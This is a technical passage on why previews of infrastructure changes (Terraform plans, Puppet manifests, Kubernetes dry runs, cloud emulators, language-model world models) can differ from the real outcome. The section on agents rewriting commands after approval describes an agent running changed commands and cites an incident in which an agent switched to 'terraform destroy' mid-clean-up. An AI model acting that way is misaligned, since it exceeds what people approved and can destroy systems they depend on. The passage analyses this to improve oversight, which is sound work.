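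This is an example of nondeterministic provisioning, in which the request and the starting state available to the predictor don't determine the result. The provider may choose a zone strictly by how full each one is, rather than at random, but a predictor without those figures can't anticipate the choice. The change is safe only if every possible outcome satisfies the rule.

### Where the variation comes from

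A short request can leave many details undecided. In the sample plan in Open Policy Agent's tutorial, the user sets only the machine image and size of a new server. The plan marks 28 of the server's attributes as unknown until the apply step, including its zone, public address and firewall groups.

Defaults supply some of the values that a change leaves unspecified, and a predictor can work out some of these in advance. For example, a new AWS read replica inherits its setting for automatic minor upgrades from the source database, so a tool can predict the setting by reading the source. Other defaults are set by the remote service or the Terraform provider and can change with a new version, as in HashiCorp's support case about the unpinned provider.

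The same name can also refer to different software at different times. Publishers of container images (packaged programs) often attach the label "latest" to their newest release and move it each time they publish another. Both the preview and the result contain the word "latest", so comparing them shows no difference, but two servers that start a day apart may run different software. The same happens when a configuration asks for a package without giving a version. A team can avoid this by naming an exact version or, for an image, a digest, which is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents.

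The capacity available in each zone also varies. High Scalability's *Strategy* quotes a notice in which Amazon said it would stop customers from launching servers in a crowded zone if they had nothing running there already. Suppose the agent avoids the random choice by assigning the new B to zone 3, where the company has had no servers since it removed C. Terraform deletes the old B, and AWS then refuses to create the new one, leaving the company with one replica instead of the two shown in the preview. Naming the zone avoided the random choice but made the change depend on that zone having space.

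### Terraform's contract between plan and apply

A Terraform provider plans each change twice, once before approval and once during the apply step, and must keep to every definite value it has planned. HashiCorp calls the first plan the initial planned state and the second the final planned state. The new state describes the object after the change.

An unknown value may stay unknown in the final planned state or become any value of the right type. The new state can't contain unknown values, because it describes something that exists.

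| Attribute | Initial planned state | Final planned state | New state | Terraform's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of new B | large | large | large | Accepts it |
| Zone of new B | unknown | unknown | zone 1 | Accepts it |
| A numerical maximum | 5 | 5 | 12 | Reports an error |

"Any value of the right type" is a weak condition. A zone is a text value, so both zone 1 and zone 3 are acceptable, and Terraform would report success after placing both replicas in the same zone. The contract ensures that the result matches what the plan stated, but it doesn't ensure that values the plan left open satisfy the company's rule.

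HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.12 Compatibility for Providers* explains that Terraform versions before 0.12 accepted and saved results that contradicted the plan, usually without anyone noticing. Version 0.12 added a check that reports "Provider produced inconsistent result after apply". But contradictions were so common in existing providers that HashiCorp exempted providers built on the original development kit.

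For those providers, Terraform only writes a warning to its log. HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors* points out that most environments run Terraform with logging off, so few people see it. *Terraform WARN*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, adds that older providers break the rules constantly, though usually in ways that don't matter. If a provider uses the older kit, a run without errors is therefore weaker evidence that it followed the rules.

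A hidden contradiction can still cause an error elsewhere. Suppose a firewall rule uses a server's address, and the provider predicts that address wrongly. Terraform plans the firewall rule with the predicted address before approval and with the real one during the apply step. The two plans differ, so Terraform reports an error about the firewall rule, even though the bug is in the code that handles servers.

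### A maximum of 5 that became 12

A developer who posts on HashiCorp's forum as abdulelrahwan described a case in which Terraform's plan predicted the wrong value. The developer's own provider let users set a field called `maximum`. If other settings required a maximum of at least 12 and a user asked for 5, the remote service used 12 instead of rejecting the request. Terraform reported an inconsistent result because the plan contained 5 and the service returned 12.

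The developer considered this outcome acceptable and didn't want to copy the service's logic into the provider, because the logic might change. However, Terraform's rules don't allow the provider to plan 12 when the user has written 5. Someone on the forum suggested two fixes. The provider could reject a disallowed value during planning, with a message to change it. Or it could have two fields, `maximum` for the user's request and `actual_maximum` for the value the service chooses. The plan would show `actual_maximum` as unknown, which is at least accurate.

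Terraform can make this comparison only after the provider has changed the remote system. By the time the error appears, the service is already using 12. If a company's rule limited the maximum to 10, the plan would have passed the policy check, but the real setting would break the rule. The error alerts the team but doesn't reverse the change.

The same error can appear even when the change has worked. Many cloud services are eventually consistent, meaning that an update takes time to reach all the machines that answer queries. According to HashiCorp, if Terraform queries a service for an object too soon after the service reports creating it, the service finds nothing and Terraform reports that the resource "was present, but now absent". Only some providers retry the query. A second run of the same change might succeed only because the update spread faster.

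The object may then exist in the cloud but be missing from the state file. HashiCorp recommends confirming that it exists and importing it into the state file, or deleting it and applying the change again if the team can safely recreate it. An AI agent that treats the error as an ordinary failure and reruns the change could create a second copy.

### How a rule can miss an unknown value

A policy program also can't distinguish an unknown value from one that nobody set if it reads only the `planned_values` section of HashiCorp's exported plan. That section omits unknown values or shows them as null. A separate field, `after_unknown`, lists them.

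Suppose the company writes its zone rule as a prohibition that reports a violation if the new B's zone equals A's. The new B has no zone in the preview, so the comparison never succeeds. The list of violations stays empty, and the plan passes.

TFLint, a program that checks Terraform files, can run Open Policy Agent rules. TFLint's *Handling unknown/null/undefined values* uses two opposite rules to demonstrate the problem. One reports a storage bucket whose name doesn't begin with "example-com-", and the other reports a bucket whose name does, so every possible name breaks one of them. But if the name is unknown, neither rule reports anything, because Open Policy Agent stops evaluating a rule when it reaches an undefined value.

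A check can miss objects when their number is unknown. In another TFLint example, a rule limits disks to 30 GB, and the configuration creates an unknown number of 50 GB disks. TFLint treats that number as zero, so the rule has no disks to test.

Other policy programs can handle missing values differently. HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check Failed* describes a rule that required a tag on every resource. The check failed even though the configuration was correct, because the tag was undefined on an old object that Terraform was about to replace. A team therefore has to test how its own rules handle missing values.

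A single unknown part can also hide the known parts around it. In *New S3 bucket and policy*, forum user bullpup597 wanted the plan to show the access policy for a new storage bucket, but the plan marked the entire policy as unknown. The policy was a single piece of text that included a value not yet available, and Terraform can't represent text that is partly known. It would therefore be impossible to check the policy against a rule banning public access when planning the bucket's creation. Once the bucket existed, plans showed later changes to the policy in full.

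Lists can have the same problem. In ddetering's *Sentinel checks of mixed values (references and constants)*, a company wanted to check which parts of a network could reach a service. When one entry in the list referred to another Terraform resource, the policy program no longer received the fixed entries.

### Pass, fail or undecided

The fix is to let the policy program return a third result. A preview with unknown values describes a set of possible states, one for each way of filling in those values. The program should return "pass" if all these states satisfy the rule, "fail" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

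| Healthy replicas in the preview | Result |
|---|---|
| A in zone 1, new B in zone 3 | Pass |
| A in zone 1, new B in zone 1 | Fail |
| A in zone 1, new B in an unknown zone | Undecided |
| A in zone 1, C in zone 3, new B in an unknown zone | Pass |

A program can't try every possible name or address, but it can evaluate a rule piece by piece. A comparison that involves an unknown value is normally undecided. A rule that requires all of several conditions fails if any of them fails, passes if they all pass, and is otherwise undecided. A rule that requires at least one of several conditions passes if any of them passes, fails if they all fail, and is otherwise undecided. In the table's last row, A and C are in different zones, so the program can decide the result without information about the new B.

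This method is sometimes too cautious. When a name is unknown, TFLint's two opposite rules are each undecided, so the method returns "undecided" for the pair. The right answer is "fail", because no name could satisfy both. But the method never returns "pass" when some possible value of the unknowns would break the rule. It relies on the plan to mark unknowns correctly, so it wouldn't have helped with the maximum, which the plan gave as a definite 5.

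Teams can add the third result to existing tools. TFLint recommends an extra rule that reports any unknown bucket name, and a policy that reads Terraform plans can check the `after_unknown` field. Terraform's own checks, which users write in the configuration, already have the statuses "pass", "fail", "error" and "unknown".

The simplest way to handle an undecided case is to refuse the plan until someone supplies the missing value. AWS lets customers choose the zone for a read replica, so here the agent would write zone 2 into the configuration, and the next preview would show it.

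If nobody can supply the value, the team can check again once it is known. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* describes a newer policy system that tests a rule during planning if the necessary values are available and otherwise waits until Terraform has made the changes. Someone then has to correct any violation by hand. HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks* notes that in HCP Terraform, Sentinel and Open Policy Agent run only during planning, so a team using them would have to build the later check itself.

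A late check is useful if the violation does little harm at first. Two replicas in one zone are a risk, but both still work, and the team can move one. If a change deletes data or exposes it to the internet, the check may come too late. Splitting the replacement of B into two changes would be safer. The first change adds the new B while the old one keeps running. The team then reads the new replica's actual zone, and the second change removes the old B only if the rule will still hold.

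A check should count only the unknown values that its rule depends on, because almost every plan that creates something contains many unknowns, and refusing all those plans would make the check useless. Even some of the unknowns that a rule depends on turn out to be harmless. In a HashiCorp example, a plan lists two changes but the apply step makes only one, because the second resource depended on information that Terraform had to look up again during the apply step, and that information hadn't changed. A reply to scuellar in *Different output from "plan" and "apply"* describes a similar effect with AWS identifiers. Many include the object's name, so a replacement often gets the same identifier as the original, and nothing that refers to it needs updating.

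### When the order of the steps changes the result

A result can vary even if no outside service makes a choice. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) studies this in Puppet, a tool that configures individual machines. A Puppet manifest is a file that lists what a machine should contain, such as packages, files and user accounts. Puppet may process these items in any order unless the manifest states that one depends on another.

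One of their examples requires that the programming language Perl be absent and the compiler for the language Go be installed. On Ubuntu 14.04, a version of Linux, the Go compiler needs Perl. Suppose the machine starts with Perl but without the Go compiler.

| | Perl | Go |
|---|---|---|
| What the manifest asks for | absent | installed |
| Puppet removes Perl, then installs Go | installed | installed |
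| Puppet installs Go, then removes Perl | absent | absent |

If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go reinstalls Perl. If it installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go. Puppet reports success both times, although neither result matches the manifest.

Specifying the order doesn't solve this. If the manifest tells Puppet to remove Perl and then make sure Go is installed, and the machine already has both packages, removing Perl also removes Go, which depends on it. Puppet doesn't reinstall Go because it recorded Go as installed at the start of the run. On the next run, it finds neither package and installs Go, which restores Perl. The manifest is deterministic, but running it twice gives a different result from running it once. The only remedy is to reject the manifest, because no machine can have Go without Perl.

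Testing is a poor way to find such faults. Ten items with no stated dependencies have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n trial runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 100 trials have a 37% chance of missing the fault. Shambaugh and colleagues built a prototype that tried different orders in separate containers, but it took several hours to check manifests with fewer than ten items.

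Their main tool, also called Rehearsal, analyses the manifest without running it. It translates each item into a small program that creates, copies, tests or deletes files. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to check whether two permitted orders can give different results from the same starting state. To keep the formula small, Rehearsal first removes items whose order can't matter and ignores files that only one item affects.

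Shambaugh and colleagues tested Rehearsal on 13 manifests from public collections. It found faults in six, one of them previously unknown, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the other seven were deterministic. Most of the faults were missing dependencies between a package and its settings file. Rehearsal checked each manifest in less than two seconds with all its simplifications, but several checks ran for more than ten minutes without them. Thirteen chosen examples can't show how common these faults are, and the researchers left out manifests that run arbitrary commands, which the tool can't analyse.

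Once Rehearsal has shown that a manifest is deterministic, a rule needs testing on only one permitted order, because all of them give the same result. Shambaugh and colleagues warn that such a test would be unsound for a manifest that isn't deterministic. The rule might hold for the tested order and fail for another.

"Deterministic" here means that each starting state leads to one result. That result can differ between starting states, so the record has to be right as well. The model covers files and packages on a single machine, and wouldn't predict which zone a cloud provider will choose.

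A manifest should state only the dependencies that matter, because putting every item in a fixed order to prevent variation can create conflicts. Shambaugh and colleagues give an example with two sets of development tools that both install the packages m4 and make. The first set requires m4 before make, and the second requires make before m4. Either set works alone, but Puppet won't install them together because their requirements contradict each other.

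### States along the way

The order of steps can also break a rule temporarily, even if every order leads to the same final state. Terraform can replace an object by deleting the old one first or by creating the new one first, and the plan's list of actions records the choice as "delete, create" or "create, delete". For replica B, the two orders work as follows.

| Stage | Delete first | Create first |
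|---|---|---|
| Before the change | A, old B | A, old B |
| During the change | A | A, old B, new B |
| After the change | A, new B | A, new B |

Even if the configuration puts the new B in zone 2, deleting first leaves A as the only copy until the new B is ready. The final state satisfies the rule in either order, so a policy program that reads only `planned_values` can't tell which order the plan uses. It would also have to read the actions, and could then reject any plan that deletes a database replica before creating its replacement.

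Creating the new server first isn't always possible, because the company needs room for an extra server and some services don't allow two objects with the same name. It also doesn't fully protect the data. Terraform deletes the old B once the provider reports that the new one exists, which may be before the new one has finished copying the database. Splitting the replacement into two changes helps here too, because the team can wait until the new replica is healthy before deleting the old one.

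A partial failure can turn a temporary state into a lasting one. If Terraform deletes the old B and the provider then refuses to create a new one, A remains the only copy until somebody repairs the system. A team can find such risks by testing the rule on the state after every step, not just the last. With k steps in a fixed order, there are k states to test, but if the steps can run in any order, there may be as many as 2^k, counting the starting state. These tests cover interruptions between steps, but a single step can also stop halfway, for instance leaving a server running without its firewall settings.

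Some Terraform plans are designed to cover only part of a change. In the exported plan, the `complete` field is false if at least one more round of planning and applying is expected. The state after the first round is then another intermediate state, and a policy program can check this field to avoid treating that state as final.

### When an agent rewrites its commands after approval

An AI agent can change a request before it reaches the cloud. Suppose an engineer approves the agent's proposal to replace B, and the agent then rewrites the commands instead of running the approved ones. The policy program tested one change, a, but the system receives another, a′. The team knows that I(P(r, a)) holds, but the resulting state is E(s, a′). Even if the record is correct and the predictor is perfect, the check doesn't cover a′.

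Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same instructions can produce different commands. The approved command might create the new B in zone 2, while the rewritten one leaves out the zone, so B is placed in a random one. The model's input may also have changed since the approval, for example because a tool returned new output. The chance of a difference that matters grows with the number of commands in the job.

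The remedy is to store the approved commands and run exactly those, as Terraform does with a saved plan. If some details have to stay open, Terraform's comparison of the initial and final planned states is a good model. The agent could fill in values that the approved version marked as unknown, but changing any value the engineer saw would send the proposal back for another check. A filled-in value that affects a rule would need its own check.

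Sometimes an agent has a good reason to change its commands. If AWS refuses to create a server in zone 3, repeating the approved command may never work. The agent should then submit its new commands as a new proposal with a new preview. During an outage, a team may not want to wait for this. But treating a new method as part of the old task can be dangerous, as in the DataTalks.Club incident, where the agent switched to `terraform destroy` partway through a clean-up.

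Running exactly the approved commands removes only the variation that the agent adds. The result can still differ between runs if those commands specify the "latest" image or leave the zone blank.

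## What does a preview leave out?

A preview can miss some of a change's effects because the predictor describes only part of the system. A change can affect something outside that description even if exactly the approved commands run, the record is correct, nothing changes before the commit, and the request has only one possible result.

Suppose the company again has three healthy replicas, and an AI agent proposes removing C. Last year another team set up a nightly backup that copies the database from C at 3 am, because reading from A or B would slow down customers' requests. The team created the backup job by hand, so neither the Terraform files nor the state file lists it.

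| Object | Preview | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| Replica A | healthy | healthy |
| Replica B | healthy | healthy |
| Replica C | removed | removed |
| Nightly backup | not listed | has nothing to copy |

The company still has two healthy replicas in different zones, every value in the plan is right, and Terraform reports success. But C was the backup job's only source, so the company gets no new backups starting the next night, and it may not notice until it needs one. A refresh can't find the job either, because the state file doesn't list it.

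The company might also have a rule that a working job must back up the customer database every night. If the policy program searches the plan for backup jobs that have lost their source, it finds none and reports no violations. If it requires the plan to list a working job, it rejects every plan, including harmless ones. Neither version tests the real backup. The coverage premise fails because the rule concerns an object that the plan doesn't contain.

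### Errors and silent effects

The backup job is an unmodeled resource, meaning an object, limit or side effect that exists in the real system but not in the predictor's description. Here are some other examples.

| What the preview omits | Example |
|---|---|
| A quota or service limit | The company's account allows 20 servers and already has 20 |
| An inherited permission | A new folder has no access rules of its own, but its parent folder lets every contractor read the contents |
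| A cascading deletion | Deleting a customer's record also deletes the customer's orders, because a database setting links them |
| A controller that reacts later | An auto-scaler removes servers an hour after somebody lowers its minimum |
| A person or program that relies on the object | The finance team's monthly report reads from C |

Some omissions make the apply step fail, while others let it succeed and break a rule. If the quota is full, the provider returns an error instead of creating another server. The inherited permission lets contractors read the new folder without causing an error, so the team may never find out.

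Providers can treat similar dependencies differently. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) points out that AWS refuses to delete a private network that still contains an internet gateway. But when a user deletes a Kubernetes namespace (a named group of objects), Kubernetes deletes everything in it. A preview that lists only the namespace would show one deletion, even if the namespace contains ten databases.

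An error is usually safer than a silent effect, but it can still do harm. For example, Terraform may delete a replica before the provider rejects the request to create its replacement.

### What a Kubernetes dry run includes

The Kubernetes dry run omits less than many previews, because the API server processes the request itself. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, explains where the processing stops. A user adds the setting `dryRun=All` to a request that creates, replaces, edits or deletes an object. For an edit, the server then does the following:

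1. It checks that the user has permission to make the request.
2. It merges the edit with the stored object and fills in default values.
3. It lets admission controllers alter the object.
4. It validates the result and lets other admission controllers refuse it.
5. It returns the finished object without saving it.

A dry run returns the same errors as a real request, such as "already exists" if the request creates an object that already exists, or "not found" if it updates a missing one. But the server saves nothing during a dry run, so the dry run of one step can't include the result of an earlier step. If a change creates an object and then edits it, the dry run of the edit returns "not found", although the real sequence would work.

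The design also leaves some generated values empty, such as an object's unique ID and any randomly chosen name, because the real request would produce different ones. A rule about names can therefore miss randomly chosen ones, just as it can miss Terraform's unknown values.

### Side effects during a dry run

Some Kubernetes admission controllers have side effects. One enforces quotas by deducting each request from a team's allowance. If it also deducted dry runs, a team could use up its allowance without creating anything. Kubernetes' developers therefore planned to check every built-in controller and change the ones with side effects.

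They couldn't do this for webhooks, which are admission programs that an organisation runs itself and the API server calls over the network. A company might have a webhook that adds every new database to an inventory. The API server marks dry-run requests when it sends them to the webhook, so the webhook can skip the inventory entry.

The webhook's owner must also declare, in a setting named `sideEffects`, that the webhook has no side effects or none during dry runs. If a webhook that applies to the request lacks this declaration, the server refuses the whole dry run, because skipping only the webhook would leave its changes out of the preview. The declaration is a promise by the owner, so if it is false, the webhook could still alter the inventory during a preview.

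### Why no workload starts

Most of the work in a cluster happens after the API server saves an object. Programs called controllers (separate from admission controllers) watch the saved objects and try to make the cluster match them. For example, a Deployment is an object that specifies how many copies of a program Kubernetes should keep running. Once the server saves it, one controller creates a second object to maintain that number, and another creates a Pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs) for each copy. The scheduler then assigns each Pod to a machine, which downloads the program and starts it.

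Each step starts when an object from the previous step appears in storage. A dry run saves nothing, so the controllers have nothing to react to. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, part of the documentation for Knative (a system for running web services on Kubernetes), states that a dry run starts no Pods and contacts no external systems. It doesn't, for example, look up which version of a container image a label refers to, or test whether the program is ready to receive traffic.

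The dry run checks quotas, but only those that apply to the submitted object. A limit on processor use applies to Pods, and a dry run of a Deployment creates none. If a Deployment asks for three Pods and the quota has room for one, the dry run can still pass. The real request would also succeed, and Kubernetes would refuse the extra Pods only when a controller tried to create them.

Suppose the company runs its customer database in Kubernetes, and an agent reduces the requested number of copies from three to two. A dry run can test the rule "Every database must be configured with at least two copies", because the returned object contains the requested number after any webhook changes. It can't test "At least two healthy copies must be running in different zones", because the object doesn't show which copy a controller will remove, where the others are running or whether they are healthy.

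The preview can also leave out whole objects. When Kubernetes announced the beta of `kubectl diff`, the command couldn't yet show pruned objects, which an apply deletes because the user's files no longer list them.

### Cloud rules that ordinary checks miss

Cloud providers enforce many rules that planning tools don't check. In Microsoft's Azure, for example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. Terraform accepts a configuration that puts them in different regions, but Azure rejects it. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes Zodiac, a tool that finds such rules automatically.

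Zodiac searched public Terraform projects for patterns, such as two connected resources that almost always have the same region. It found about 9,800 possible rules, and statistical filters removed about 5,600 of them. To test a remaining rule, Zodiac deployed two nearly identical configurations, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. It accepted the rule if the first worked and the second failed. The final set had 510 rules for 52 types of Azure resource.

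They then tested existing checks on about 500 configurations that broke these rules. Terraform's built-in validation flagged 11.74% of them, but mostly for unrelated syntax faults. It reported a real violation in only about 4% of the configurations.

When the researchers deployed such configurations, 74.94% of the errors appeared when Terraform sent the request to create a resource. In 2.43% of cases, the deployment seemed to succeed but left the cloud in a state that differed from Terraform's expected state. For example, an Azure subnet can use only one route table, which determines where the subnet's traffic goes. If a configuration attaches two, one can silently replace the other. If the lost table sent traffic through a firewall, the traffic might bypass it.

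The 2.43% doesn't measure how common silent effects are, because Zodiac accepted a rule only if breaking it caused an error or a mismatch that Terraform could detect. Removing C causes neither, so the sample would not have included the lost backup.

The errors can also take a lot of work to fix. Two private networks with overlapping address ranges can both deploy successfully, and the conflict appears only when Terraform tries to connect them. Azure doesn't allow most changes to a network's address range, so the team may have to delete and rebuild a network and everything in it. Qiu and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, fixing an average violation means recreating about seven types of resource.

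Zodiac found violations in 85 public projects, 2.0% of those it checked, and in four official usage examples for Terraform's Azure provider. But 29 of the 539 rules it first accepted were false. One required certain virtual machines to name a source image, which is necessary for the usual way of creating them but not for a rarer one. A policy program with that rule would have blocked a valid configuration.

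### Static checks compared with live deployment

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured a similar gap for infrastructure code written by language models. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks involving 58 AWS services. For each task, a model writes a CloudFormation template from a plain English description. The researchers' system, IaCGen, checks the template's format, runs a static analysis tool on it, and then deploys it on AWS. If a step fails, IaCGen returns the error to the model, which tries again.

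Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed during live deployment. Between 20.8% and 30.2% of first attempts deployed successfully, depending on the model. With feedback, Claude 3.5 went from 30.2%, the highest first-attempt rate, to 95.5% within 15 attempts.

The 42.7% includes mistakes that a better static check could catch. The most common deployment error was a parameter with no value, often because the model wrote code that relied on an existing network or login key. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

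The test account was empty and had AWS's default quotas. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant a template couldn't conflict with existing servers, use up a nearly full quota or damage anything another team relied on. The results therefore provide little evidence about the kind of omission in the replica example.

A template can also rely on objects it doesn't list. While building the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected templates from AWS's samples and GitHub. Of the 465 that passed the syntax check, only 200 remained after deployment tests in the sandbox. The researchers then had to fix problems such as missing networks and references to separately managed resources. Some of these templates may have worked in their original accounts.

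Even a successful deployment is weak evidence that a template satisfies a team's rules. Among the generated templates that deployed and had relevant security policies, only 8.4% met all of those policies.

### How accurate are cloud emulators?

A team can also preview a change on an emulator, a program that imitates a cloud service on the team's own computer. This costs almost nothing and can't damage the real system. Unlike a plan, an emulator can show how a sequence of requests works together.

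In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues tested two popular emulators, Microsoft's Azurite and the third-party LocalStack. They sent the same requests to each emulator and to the real service, then compared the responses and the stored data. They found differences in 94 of the 255 operations they tested (37%).

These differences can make an emulator wrongly accept or wrongly reject a request. Azurite accepted a badly formed web address that Azure rejected, so a change could pass on the emulator and fail in production. LocalStack implemented one of AWS's regional rules incorrectly and rejected a request that AWS accepted. Five of the ten software projects that Mazhar and colleagues examined had tests whose results depended on whether they ran on an emulator or the real cloud.

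The 37% includes every operation that differed at least once when the researchers deliberately varied the inputs, so it is not the error rate for ordinary requests. But they didn't test performance or recovery from faults, so the emulators may differ from the real services in other ways too.

Emulators leave out much of the cloud. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that LocalStack covers 95 of more than 240 AWS services, and only part of each. Moto, the emulator it is built on, supports 31% of the operations for AWS's main server service and 11% of those for its network firewall. LocalStack also lets a user delete a private network that still contains an internet gateway. AWS could therefore reject a change that passed every test on the emulator.

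An emulator can leave things out on purpose. The emulator cloudemu can store Kubernetes objects but doesn't run the controllers or the scheduler, so its Pods never start. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes performance tests on emulated AWS services and warns that the emulator, Moto, doesn't imitate AWS's delays or request-rate limits. An agent that sends hundreds of requests at once might succeed on Moto but hit those limits on AWS.

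Whether an omission matters depends on the purpose of the test. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) benchmarks language models on LocalStack instead of AWS, partly to remove differences caused by the restrictions of individual accounts. This makes the models easier to compare. But a company about to change its own account needs a preview that includes those restrictions.

Mazhar and colleagues' tool runs a test on the real cloud if the test uses an operation that the emulator is known to get wrong, and on the emulator otherwise. A team could do the same for previews, using a separate test account for those operations.

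### Network models and real routers

Operators of large computer networks can use a network verifier to predict how traffic will flow after a configuration change, but routers from different manufacturers can react differently to similar settings. If the verifier models a router incorrectly, it may approve a change that cuts off part of the network.

*Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (2020) describes Hoyan, a verifier for the network that connects Alibaba's data centres. That network has on the order of 100 routers from several manufacturers, each with roughly 1,000 lines of configuration, according to netverify's *The Practice of Network Verification in Alibaba Global WAN*. Hoyan continuously checks its own router models for flaws that engineers can then correct. Its developers reported nearly 100% accuracy, but only after finding and fixing around ten differences between manufacturers.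 They also credited Hoyan with cutting the failure rate of network updates by more than half in 2019.

Alibaba still uses Hoyan every day. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *New Evolution of Hoyan* that it helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by wrong configurations from 56% to 5%. Other improvements may have contributed, and the share would also fall if incidents with other causes became more common. Still, the result suggests that a predictor can be very useful if its owner keeps correcting it.

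The tool Metha tests other network verifiers for such flaws. It generates valid router configurations, compares each verifier's prediction with the behaviour of real router software, and treats any difference as a bug in the verifier's model. Some bugs appear only with a rare combination of settings, so Metha tests many combinations.

### The cost of keeping a model up to date

A more detailed model can catch more violations before they reach the real system, but someone has to build it and keep it up to date. *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing* (2024) notes that simulating cloud resources for a test can easily require more complex code than the program being tested.

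Cloud providers also keep adding and changing services. Bhatnagar and colleagues count more than 800 contributors and 10,000 revisions to the AWS emulator LocalStack over ten years, yet it still covers less than half of AWS's services. They argue that providers have little reason to build good emulators, because customers pay to test in the real cloud. According to Quarkus, an open-source software project, LocalStack has archived its free community edition. Without updates, any old copy that a team keeps using would fall further behind AWS.

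Automation could make this work cheaper. Zodiac completed its search in under two hours and its deployment tests within three days, and each test cost less than a dollar. A team could therefore repeat the process when Azure changes.

In *The Terraform Plan Validation Gap That Caused a Production Outage*, John suggests another source of rules, the machine-readable descriptions of its services that AWS began publishing in June 2025. These include limits such as the maximum length of a text. He notes that some limits appear only in the ordinary documentation, so people would have to add those by hand. People can make mistakes when they do this. John's own sample rule uses a limit that seems doubtful for the kind of access policy it covers, and a limit that is too low would block valid plans.

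Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model read the documentation and write the emulator. For each type of resource, it writes a small formal model that lists the resource's possible states, the operations that change them and the conditions for each operation. For example, a public address can't be deleted while a network card is using it. In an early test, this emulator matched AWS on 11 of 12 sequences of requests, while one that the same language model wrote directly as ordinary code matched on 3.

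Twelve sequences are far too few to show how reliable the method is. Documentation also has gaps. Mazhar and colleagues found that Azure's formal description of its Blob storage service gave value constraints for only 63 of 107 parameters. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore plan to compare the emulator with the real cloud regularly and correct any differences.

These methods mostly model the provider's behaviour, and none of them would show that another team's backup reads from C. The company has to find that out from its own system, for instance by checking which programs have connected to C recently. The check needs to cover a long enough period, because a list of the connections open at 2 pm would miss a job that runs at 3 am, and a week of records could miss the monthly finance report. Once the company finds the backup job, it can add the job to the Terraform configuration with a reference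 to C, so that later previews include both the job and its source.

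## How accurate is a preview predicted by a language model?

Many systems have no planning tool or dry run. Suppose the company's database host offers only a web page with a "Remove" button beside each replica. An AI agent assigned to remove replica C can't preview the result through the host, but it can use a language model to predict the page that would appear after the click. Researchers call a model used this way a world model.

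Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a full procedure for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

1. The agent proposes an action, such as clicking "Remove" beside C.
2. The world model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. It predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
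4. It lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break.
5. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score.
6. If the score is low enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it receives the prediction as feedback and proposes something else.

Chen and colleagues include the longer-term prediction in step 3 because some harm appears late. For example, an agent might get a project running by changing the operating system's own version of Python, which breaks other programs that depend on it.

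### No contract and no placeholders

A language model has no contract like Terraform's that requires its predictions to match the actual result or requires it to mark unknown values. A team can instruct the model to write "unknown" for values it can't predict, but the model may give a plausible value instead.

Some training methods reward a model for inventing plausible values. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces language models that simulate websites, terminals and other tools so that agents can practise on them. Its scoring accepts an invented process number if the format and range are right, and accepts plausible contents for files that existed before the agent started. This is sensible for practice, but in a preview an invented value looks the same as a known one. When the company replaces B, a Terraform plan would show the new zone as unknown, but a language model might write "zone 2",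 and the policy program would then pass the change.

The model's prediction also relies only on its prompt and training. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the real state may be too large for one prompt, so a fixed selection from it can omit evidence that the result depends on. Coded tools also have gaps, which their owners can usually list, but a language model's gaps are harder to list and may vary from one run to the next.

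### Early tests

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 text games. Each game's program recorded the complete state before and after every action, so the researchers could check each prediction exactly. GPT-4 received the true current state, the action and, in most tests, the game's rules.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Best accuracy when something changed |
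|---|---|
| Direct effects of the action | 77.1% |
| Changes that follow on their own | 49.7% |
| Both at once | 59.9% |

GPT-4 predicted the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on, much better than the changes that follow, such as the cup in the sink filling with water. When it had to predict both at once, it often left out the later changes. A model could similarly predict that replica C disappears but miss that the nightly backup has lost its source.

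Four of the researchers tried the task themselves on the five games where GPT-4 did worst. They averaged 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for GPT-4 on the same sample.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) applied the idea to websites. Its system, WebDreamer, uses a language model to predict the results of possible actions before the agent chooses one. It did better on three benchmarks than agents that chose without predictions. It was also 4–5 times more efficient than tree search, which tries actions on the site and undoes the bad ones, though real websites often don't allow this. But WebDreamer was designed to complete more tasks. A planner can work well with many wrong predictions if it still ranks the best action first, whereas a single wrong detail may cause a safety check to fail.

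### Newer measurements

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared large models given three examples in the prompt with much smaller models trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real result exactly.

| Environment | Best large model with examples | Best trained small model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
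| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to outside tools) | 0.0% | 49.3% |

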